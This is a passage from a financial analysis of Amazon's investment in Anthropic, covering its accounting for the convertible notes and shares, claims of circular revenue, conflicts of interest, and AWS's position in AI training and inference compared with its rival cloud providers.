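Anthropic has to repay any notes that Amazon hasn't converted before they mature. Amazon can take the money in cash or, as Zinner explains, subtract the amount from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial contracts. Either way, Amazon would get back only the face value, about $5 billion for the remaining notes, so it will want to convert them first unless Anthropic's share price collapses.

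### Why the gains raise profit but not free cash flow

Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at about $74 billion at the end of March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and at $238.7 billion at the end of September, after investing only $10 billion more. Not all of this increase counted as profit, because Amazon had to account for the shares and the notes differently.

Until the listing, Amazon valued its Anthropic preferred shares at the last price investors had paid for similar shares. When a new funding round set a higher price, Amazon added the increase to its net income. The May round alone added about $50.5 billion before tax. The third quarter had no new round, and the adjustment was only $39 million. Amazon revalues the notes every quarter, but it records those gains in other comprehensive income, which is separate from net income.

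*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that on September 30 Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic, which counts them as a debt, valued them at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal because a liability's value also reflects the issuer's own credit, but $15.7 billion is a large gap for the same instrument on the same day.

Amazon recorded $62.9 billion of gains on its investments in private companies in the first nine months of 2026, most of them from Anthropic. Its free cash flow for the twelve months to September was minus $42.4 billion. A higher valuation brings in no cash, so Amazon subtracts such gains from net income when it calculates operating cash flow. Selling the shares would produce cash but would not raise free cash flow, which excludes purchases and sales of investments.

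The gains can also make Amazon's profits misleading from one quarter to the next. Its operating income rose from $17.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $28.1 billion a year later, but its net income fell slightly, from $21.2 billion to $20.7 billion, mainly because the earlier quarter included $9.5 billion of gains on Anthropic. Such gains will probably raise net income in the fourth quarter of 2026, because Amazon carried its preferred shares in Anthropic at $92.5 billion at the end of September, and they were worth about $136 billion at the offer price.

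### Selling Claude through AWS

Companies can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider. On AWS, they can use Bedrock or Anthropic's own platform, which they access through their AWS account. They don't need a new contract or a separate bill, and they can apply the security controls they already have. AWS keeps part of what they pay. More than 100,000 customers were running Claude on AWS by April 2026.

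Anthropic depends heavily on sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that these sales grew from 11% of the company's revenue in 2023 to 44% in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's revenue for those months was about $33 billion, so the marketplace sales came to nearly $15 billion. The figures don't show Amazon's share separately.

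Anthropic counts the full price of each sale through a cloud provider as revenue and the provider's cut as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic's fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so they were at least that much, or about a sixth of its $16.3 billion of revenue in that period. Amazon earns money from Anthropic by renting it computing power and by receiving a share of these fees.

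### Does Amazon fund its own revenue?

Critics call deals like this circular. Amazon invests in Anthropic, Anthropic spends the money at AWS, and AWS reports faster growth. Investors then value Anthropic more highly because it has more computing power, and Amazon reports a gain on its Anthropic shares. In the extreme case, a supplier could create the appearance of demand by paying for its own products.

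Amazon's investment is too small to pay for the whole contract. Even if Anthropic had spent all $18 billion of it on AWS, that would cover only 16% of the $110 billion minimum, or about 20 months of payments. Adding the $15 billion still in the facility would raise the share to 30%. At least 70% must come from elsewhere. Anthropic's own revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost as much as Amazon has invested in three years. At that pace, the minimum payments would take about 16% of its revenue.

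The charge was much stronger a year earlier. Zinner notes that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. Investors, including Amazon, must have paid for much of it. A year later, these costs had fallen to 55% of revenue. The improvement has stopped for now. In the third quarter of 2026, the costs were 58% of revenue, having grown by 77% from the previous quarter while revenue grew by 47%.

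To judge how much Amazon's investment could have added to AWS's growth in 2026, we can compare it with what AWS has already earned, since most of the $110 billion isn't due for years. Amazon put $10 billion into Anthropic between April and June. If Anthropic had spent all of it at AWS by September, that money would have made up about 8% of AWS's revenue for the first nine months of the year, but nearly a third of the increase over the same months of 2025. These shares are upper limits, and the true ones are probably far lower, because Anthropic raised many times as much from other investors in 2026 and also had its customers' payments to spend.

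Readers could not detect such a circle from Amazon's free cash flow. If Amazon buys $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and Anthropic spends it on AWS, Amazon has the same amount of cash as before. But free cash flow would rise by $5 billion, less what AWS spent to provide the service, because it excludes the share purchase and includes Anthropic's payment as cash from operations.

Amazon's risks are connected. If Claude lost customers, Anthropic's shares would fall, it would rent less capacity, AWS would earn less in fees, and the contract's minimum payment would be harder to collect. According to PitchBook (2026), Anthropic has a similar problem because Amazon and Google are its largest shareholders and its largest sources of revenue. If either pulled back, Anthropic would lose investment and revenue at the same time.

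### Conflicts of interest

Amazon also competes with Anthropic by selling its own AI models, including the Nova family. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and called the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic was concerned that a cloud company might prioritize its own computing needs or those of other customers, including rivals of Anthropic in which it has invested. The cloud company can also see Anthropic's prices and terms on its platform, and might learn things about Anthropic's business that help its own models.

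Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that Amazon has done any of this. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told the news site Axios in the week of the listing that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

Anthropic's main protection is that it has other suppliers. It sells Claude through the three largest clouds and runs it on several kinds of chip, so it has alternatives if AWS serves it badly. But it would still owe Amazon the minimum unless it could show a serious breach. Amazon presents the closeness as an advantage. Its chip designers and Anthropic's engineers talk almost every day, and Amazon says the resulting improvements to Trainium benefit its other customers. This may well be true, but the concern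 remains because the same conversations could teach Amazon a good deal about how Anthropic trains its models.

The ownership terms limit Amazon's formal power. Its shares carry no votes, a company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust generally has the right to elect a majority of the board. Amazon still has a strong financial reason to want Anthropic to succeed, since each $1 rise in Anthropic's share price adds about $1.9 billion to the value of Amazon's stake. This could put other AI companies that rent from AWS at a disadvantage. While capacity is short, Amazon has to decide which customers wait, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival.

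## How strong AWS is in training frontier models

Analysts who thought AWS was weak in AI in 2025 looked mainly at its revenue growth and the customers it was losing to rivals. Those who expected a recovery looked at the data centres it was building for Anthropic. None of these directly measures how strong AWS is in training. A cloud provider can grow fast by renting out chips for inference, and hosting an important training run may barely affect its growth.

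### The case that AWS had fallen behind

In the second quarter of 2025, AWS's revenue grew by 17.5%, against 32% for Google Cloud and 39% for Microsoft's cloud, Azure, according to Reuters' *Amazon tumbles after cloud computing growth disappoints investors*. On that quarter's earnings call, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked Jassy to rebut a Wall Street "narrative" that AWS was "falling behind in gen AI". Jassy answered that AWS was a far larger business and that AI was still at an early stage (Del Rey, 2025, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy unleashed a meticulous 8-minute defense of AWS' standing*). Azure had about two thirds of AWS's revenue and Google Cloud less than half, so the same amount of new business raised their growth rates more. But size doesn't explain the whole gap, because Azure was also adding more revenue in dollars than AWS, as Ontiveros and colleagues noted that September.

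Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked in October whether AWS was in "last place in AI" and found it "hard to argue otherwise". His evidence, listed in TipRanks' *Amazon Stock*, included slow growth, the allocation of Nvidia chips and start-ups' choice of cloud providers. He still recommended the shares because AWS remained the standard choice for large companies and Anthropic's training programme was about to expand. In *Amazon's stock is falling, as this trend from earnings has investors worried*, Michael Morton of MoffettNathanson described a similar debate among investors, some of whom suspected that Nvidia was sending AWS too few chips.

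The evidence on start-ups was mixed. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon’s AWS shows signs of weakness as competitors charge ahead* (2025), Josh Beck of Raymond James warned that losing young AI companies could hurt AWS once they had grown. Grammarly, a long-standing AWS customer, bought its AI services elsewhere because Bedrock didn't meet its needs on price and other points. Another start-up, Jentic, which had free credits from both Amazon and Google, found AWS easier to use. The article also cited a Gartner estimate that AWS's share of corporate spending on cloud infrastructure had fallen from almost half in 2018 to 38% in 2024, though part of that fall must predate the AI boom.

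Ontiveros and colleagues came closest to assessing how well AWS handles training. They found that AWS's EFA network was slower and harder to use than rival networks, including Nvidia's InfiniBand. AWS also had to adapt Nvidia's systems to its own network, so it offered them later. These faults matter most to smaller customers, who rent a cluster and expect it to work without much engineering. Haranas reported that AWS has since improved the hardware, introducing a network card in December 2026 with four times the bandwidth of the previous one.

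Trainium had few large users. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues expected Anthropic to be the only big outside customer for Trainium2, and to use considerably more of it than Amazon itself. That made it hard to tell how much of the chip's success in training came from the chip and how much from the skill of Anthropic's engineers.

Amazon's own models were behind too. Investing.com's *Amazon* (2025) said Nova was not keeping pace with ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and warned that customers might move to clouds with better AI tools. Amazon released Nova 2 that December. Futurum Group's *AWS re:Invent 2025* predicted that Amazon would run it on Trainium3 at almost no profit margin to undercut GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but those models were already well over a year old. In December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model that anyone can download. Xie and colleagues called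 its design very conservative, with no architectural ideas newer than January 2025, though they praised Amazon's focus on the training data.

Anthropic helps Amazon develop its chips, as DeepMind does for Google, but Amazon nearly missed the opportunity to work with Anthropic. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, AWS engineers had linked about 6,000 Nvidia chips into a cluster that was mostly unused until Anthropic began training on it. Amazon considered investing in Anthropic then, but doubted that the company would ever make money. Anthropic later used Google's cloud as well, and Google invested in early 2023, several months before Amazon did.

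### The recovery that SemiAnalysis forecast

Ontiveros and colleagues agreed that AWS had lagged, but predicted in September 2025 that its growth would pass 20% by the end of the year. They thought its results were weak mainly because it lacked a large enough AI customer. OpenAI was spending over $10 billion on cloud computing, all of it with Azure. Anthropic was spending less than half as much, and a large share went to Google, which they believed ran most of Claude's inference. But AWS had three campuses with more than 1.3 GW of capacity nearly ready for Anthropic, and they expected its revenue to rise once Anthropic started paying for them.

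They were right about growth. AWS's sales growth passed 20% in the quarter then under way and reached 24% in the next, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. A year later it was 39%.

They were only partly right about the cause, at least for training. SemiAnalysis's follow-up, *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* by Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), gave much of the credit to sales of Claude through Bedrock, which are for inference, not training. By their estimate, Bedrock made up only 4% of AWS's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 but 30% of the increase in its gross profit over the year. They expected Bedrock to add 9 percentage points to AWS's growth in the second quarter, about a quarter of the 36.7% growth AWS later reported. Anthropic also pays AWS to rent Trainium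 capacity, but the amount isn't public.

AWS is still growing more slowly than its rivals. ServerNews' *AWS нарастила выручку на 39 %, но ускорили развитие и конкуренты* (2026) reported that its rivals' growth had accelerated too, and Google Cloud's sales rose by 103% in a recent quarter, according to CRN. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that AI made up 10% of AWS's revenue in early 2026, compared with 27% of Azure's and 36% of Google Cloud's. A boom in AI therefore raises AWS's total revenue by a smaller percentage.

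AWS looks much stronger on capacity. The same analysts expected no cloud provider to build more than AWS between 2025 and 2027, and found that only Google had secured more power. Microsoft had paused data-centre projects for about a year and built its largest AI clusters slowly. AWS's speed of construction matters for training because a laboratory that needs a very large cluster has to wait until one is finished.

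### Anthropic's other suppliers

In April 2026, Anthropic called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads", but Anthropic's other contracts are at least as large. The table combines figures from Anthropic's prospectus as reported by Sean, by Zinner and by Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

| Supplier | Amount ($bn) | Period | Average per year ($bn) |
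|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | 16.5 |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | 11.0 |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | 6.7 |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | 2026 to 2029 | up to 37 at full capacity |
| Partners leasing data centres to Anthropic | 125.2 | five-year leases | 25.0 |
| Google and others, further TPU capacity | 125 to 150 (estimate) | delivery from 2028 to 2031 | not disclosed |

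Anthropic must pay the three clouds their minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but its payments to SpaceX are less certain. SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips, would receive about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all the capacity, more than three times Amazon's average minimum. However, either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. The leases are part of a programme called Anthropic Direct, through which Anthropic intends to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it.

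Amazon's share of Anthropic's commitments depends on which contracts the total includes:

| Commitments counted | Total ($bn) | Amazon's $110 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Minimums owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | 276.2 | 40% |
| The same, plus the SpaceX maximum | 396.7 | 28% |
| All purchase and lease obligations | 900.9 | 12% |
| The same, plus the further TPU capacity | 1,026 to 1,051 | 10% to 11% |

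The $900.9 billion comes from *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) and includes some non-computing spending. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives a total of $389.9 billion for the three clouds and SpaceX, which matches an earlier version of the prospectus where the Google minimum was $114.5 billion. Amazon's share of the $389.9 billion is also 28%.

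Amazon is one of several large suppliers to Anthropic by contract value, and Google is ahead of it. But all these shares are based on the minimum in Amazon's contract, which Anthropic may well exceed.

### Which chips train Claude

Contract values don't show where Anthropic trains its models, because the same contract can pay for both training and inference. Suppose Anthropic paid Google $16.5 billion a year, all for inference, and Amazon $11 billion, half for training. AWS would be its main training provider even though Google received more money. Chips also differ in price per unit of computation, and much of the contracted capacity doesn't exist yet.

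Anthropic can also move work between types of chip. Forlini reports that the company has spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip, choosing among Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. By late 2025, most of Project Rainier's chips were running inference. Anthropic does not appear to have said which chips trained any particular recent Claude model.

Anthropic's description of AWS as its primary training provider was plausible in April 2026. Converge Digest listed about 1 GW of Trainium capacity at AWS by the end of that year and a similar amount of capacity at Google, so the description would be accurate as long as AWS handled more of the training than Google. Since then, Anthropic has signed agreements with SpaceX and expanded its agreement with Google. If it trains on the new capacity, the description may already be out of date.

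### OpenAI's agreements and the backlog

OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS in November 2025. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI expanded the contract by $100 billion over eight years. Amazon was to pay $15 billion at once. The other $35 billion depends on conditions that may include a stock-market listing or an "AGI milestone", according to The Information's sources, cited by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and OpenAI also agreed to develop custom models for Amazon products such as Alexa, which suggests that Amazon didn't consider its own models sufficient. ABI Research saw the deal as significantly strengthening a relationship that had mostly involved hosting models.

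OpenAI committed to using about 2 GW of Trainium capacity, split between Trainium3 and Trainium4. This gives Trainium a second very large customer, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI will train frontier models on it. Amazon said the capacity would support Frontier (OpenAI's service for running AI agents in businesses), a related service on Bedrock, and "other advanced workloads". The first two mainly involve inference.

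Amazon's published backlog is a single total, so the part owed by the two laboratories has to be an estimate:

- OpenAI: (38 + 100) ÷ 578 = 24%
- Anthropic: 110 ÷ 578 = 19%
- Together: 248 ÷ 578 = 43%

The true share is probably a little lower, because AWS had delivered some of these services by the end of September 2026. The two 2026 agreements added $210 billion in commitments, which accounts for most of the backlog's $252 billion growth in the first half of the year.

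Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's payments to AWS are certain. Kahn notes that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back with little or no notice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay if demand disappointed. If business customers switched between Claude and OpenAI's models, AWS could keep much of the revenue. The greater danger is a fall in demand for both, which would leave AWS with two struggling customers.

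Microsoft is more exposed than Amazon by one measure. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's commitments to Microsoft were 2.5 times Azure's annual revenue. The two laboratories' commitments to AWS are about 1.3 times AWS's current annualized revenue.

Large customers also make it less risky for Amazon to develop new chips, as Futurum Group's *Is Anthropic’s $100 Billion Pact for AWS Silicon a Bargain* argued. It claimed that Anthropic obtained capacity for about $20 billion per gigawatt, less than half the usual cost. That claim is doubtful, because the figure appears to be the $100 billion minimum divided by the 5 GW maximum.

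### Demand from other customers

AWS's backlog rose by another $82 billion between June and September 2026, after both laboratories had signed their big agreements. Jassy said AWS's core computing and storage business was growing at its fastest rate in several years. Both facts are good evidence of wide demand for AWS, but not necessarily of demand for training.

Meta, for example, has a large agreement with Amazon, but it is for Graviton, Amazon's conventional processor. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Meta went to Google for accelerators, first renting GPUs and later making a large deal for TPUs.

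The evidence for Trainium is harder to interpret. Constellation Research quoted Jassy in February 2026 as expecting customers to commit to nearly all of the Trainium3 supply by mid-year, and as saying that "1,000s of companies" would eventually take part in the AI boom. But two or three customers could buy a chip's entire supply. When Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium chips, Claude was running on more than 70% of them, according to figures in gentic.news' *AWS Commits 2 Gigawatts of Trainium Capacity to OpenAI*.

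Many smaller companies use Trainium through Bedrock without knowing it. In November 2025 Garman said Trainium was handling more than half of Bedrock's tokens. Bedrock customers choose a model and never deal with the chip, so they don't need the specialist engineers that training on Trainium requires. Millward reported that Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock rose almost sevenfold in a year. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that 80–90% or more of Bedrock's customers used Anthropic's models.

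### Jassy's forecast of many competing models

Jassy expects this to change. In October 2026 he predicted that within two to three years, six to eight models would each be able to handle at least 95% of customers' work. They would differ in price, speed and strengths such as coding, and most customers would use several. In that case a cloud provider wouldn't need to own or train the best model. He thinks Bedrock, which offers a choice of models, could become as large as EC2, the server-rental service at the core of AWS.

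The best argument for this view is that AWS already profits from a model it doesn't own. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put Bedrock's operating margin at about 55% in early 2026, compared with 39% for AWS as a whole in the third quarter. Jassy's July 2025 prediction that the laboratories' costs would shift from training towards inference has also held up. Inference now brings in well over half of AWS's AI revenue.

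Those profits come mostly from Claude, however, which is the best argument against Jassy's view. Customers have so far paid for the most capable models rather than spreading their work over many adequate ones. If that continues, the laboratories that own the leading models can bargain for better terms and sell through every cloud. Microsoft now offers Claude, just as AWS offers OpenAI's models. If Jassy is right, competition among similar models would push down their prices, and AWS's share of each sale would shrink. AWS would then depend on offering cheap inference, where Trainium has done best.

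Jassy cited the history of AI programming tools, in which PyTorch overtook Google's TensorFlow after many people had expected TensorFlow to dominate. The example shows that an early leader can lose its position, but not that many competitors then share the market, since most researchers now use PyTorch.

### Two million more Nvidia chips

AWS relies on Nvidia GPUs as well as Trainium. Garman said in December 2026 that AWS already had the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and would add two million more over the next two years. If so, AWS no longer has the shortage of Nvidia chips that worried investors in 2025.

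At the pace Jassy gave in October, AWS would install about 4.5 million accelerators in two years. Two million Nvidia chips would be 44% of them. Their share of the computing power would be larger. If the Nvidia chips were only as fast as the GB300 and all the others were Trainium3, Nvidia's would provide about 62% of the new 8-bit computing speed:

(2.0 million × 5 petaflops) ÷ (2.0 million × 5 + 2.5 million × 2.5) = 62%

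Both shares will be lower if AWS installs Trainium faster, and Trainium4 should narrow the gap in speed from late 2027. Still, Amazon evidently expects many customers to keep asking for Nvidia's chips. Garman said customers like to run them alongside their other work on AWS. Companies that train their own models also want them because Nvidia's software is more mature. By offering Nvidia's chips, AWS can win these companies' business without first persuading them to adopt Trainium, but it gives up some of its cost advantage because it has to pay Nvidia's prices.
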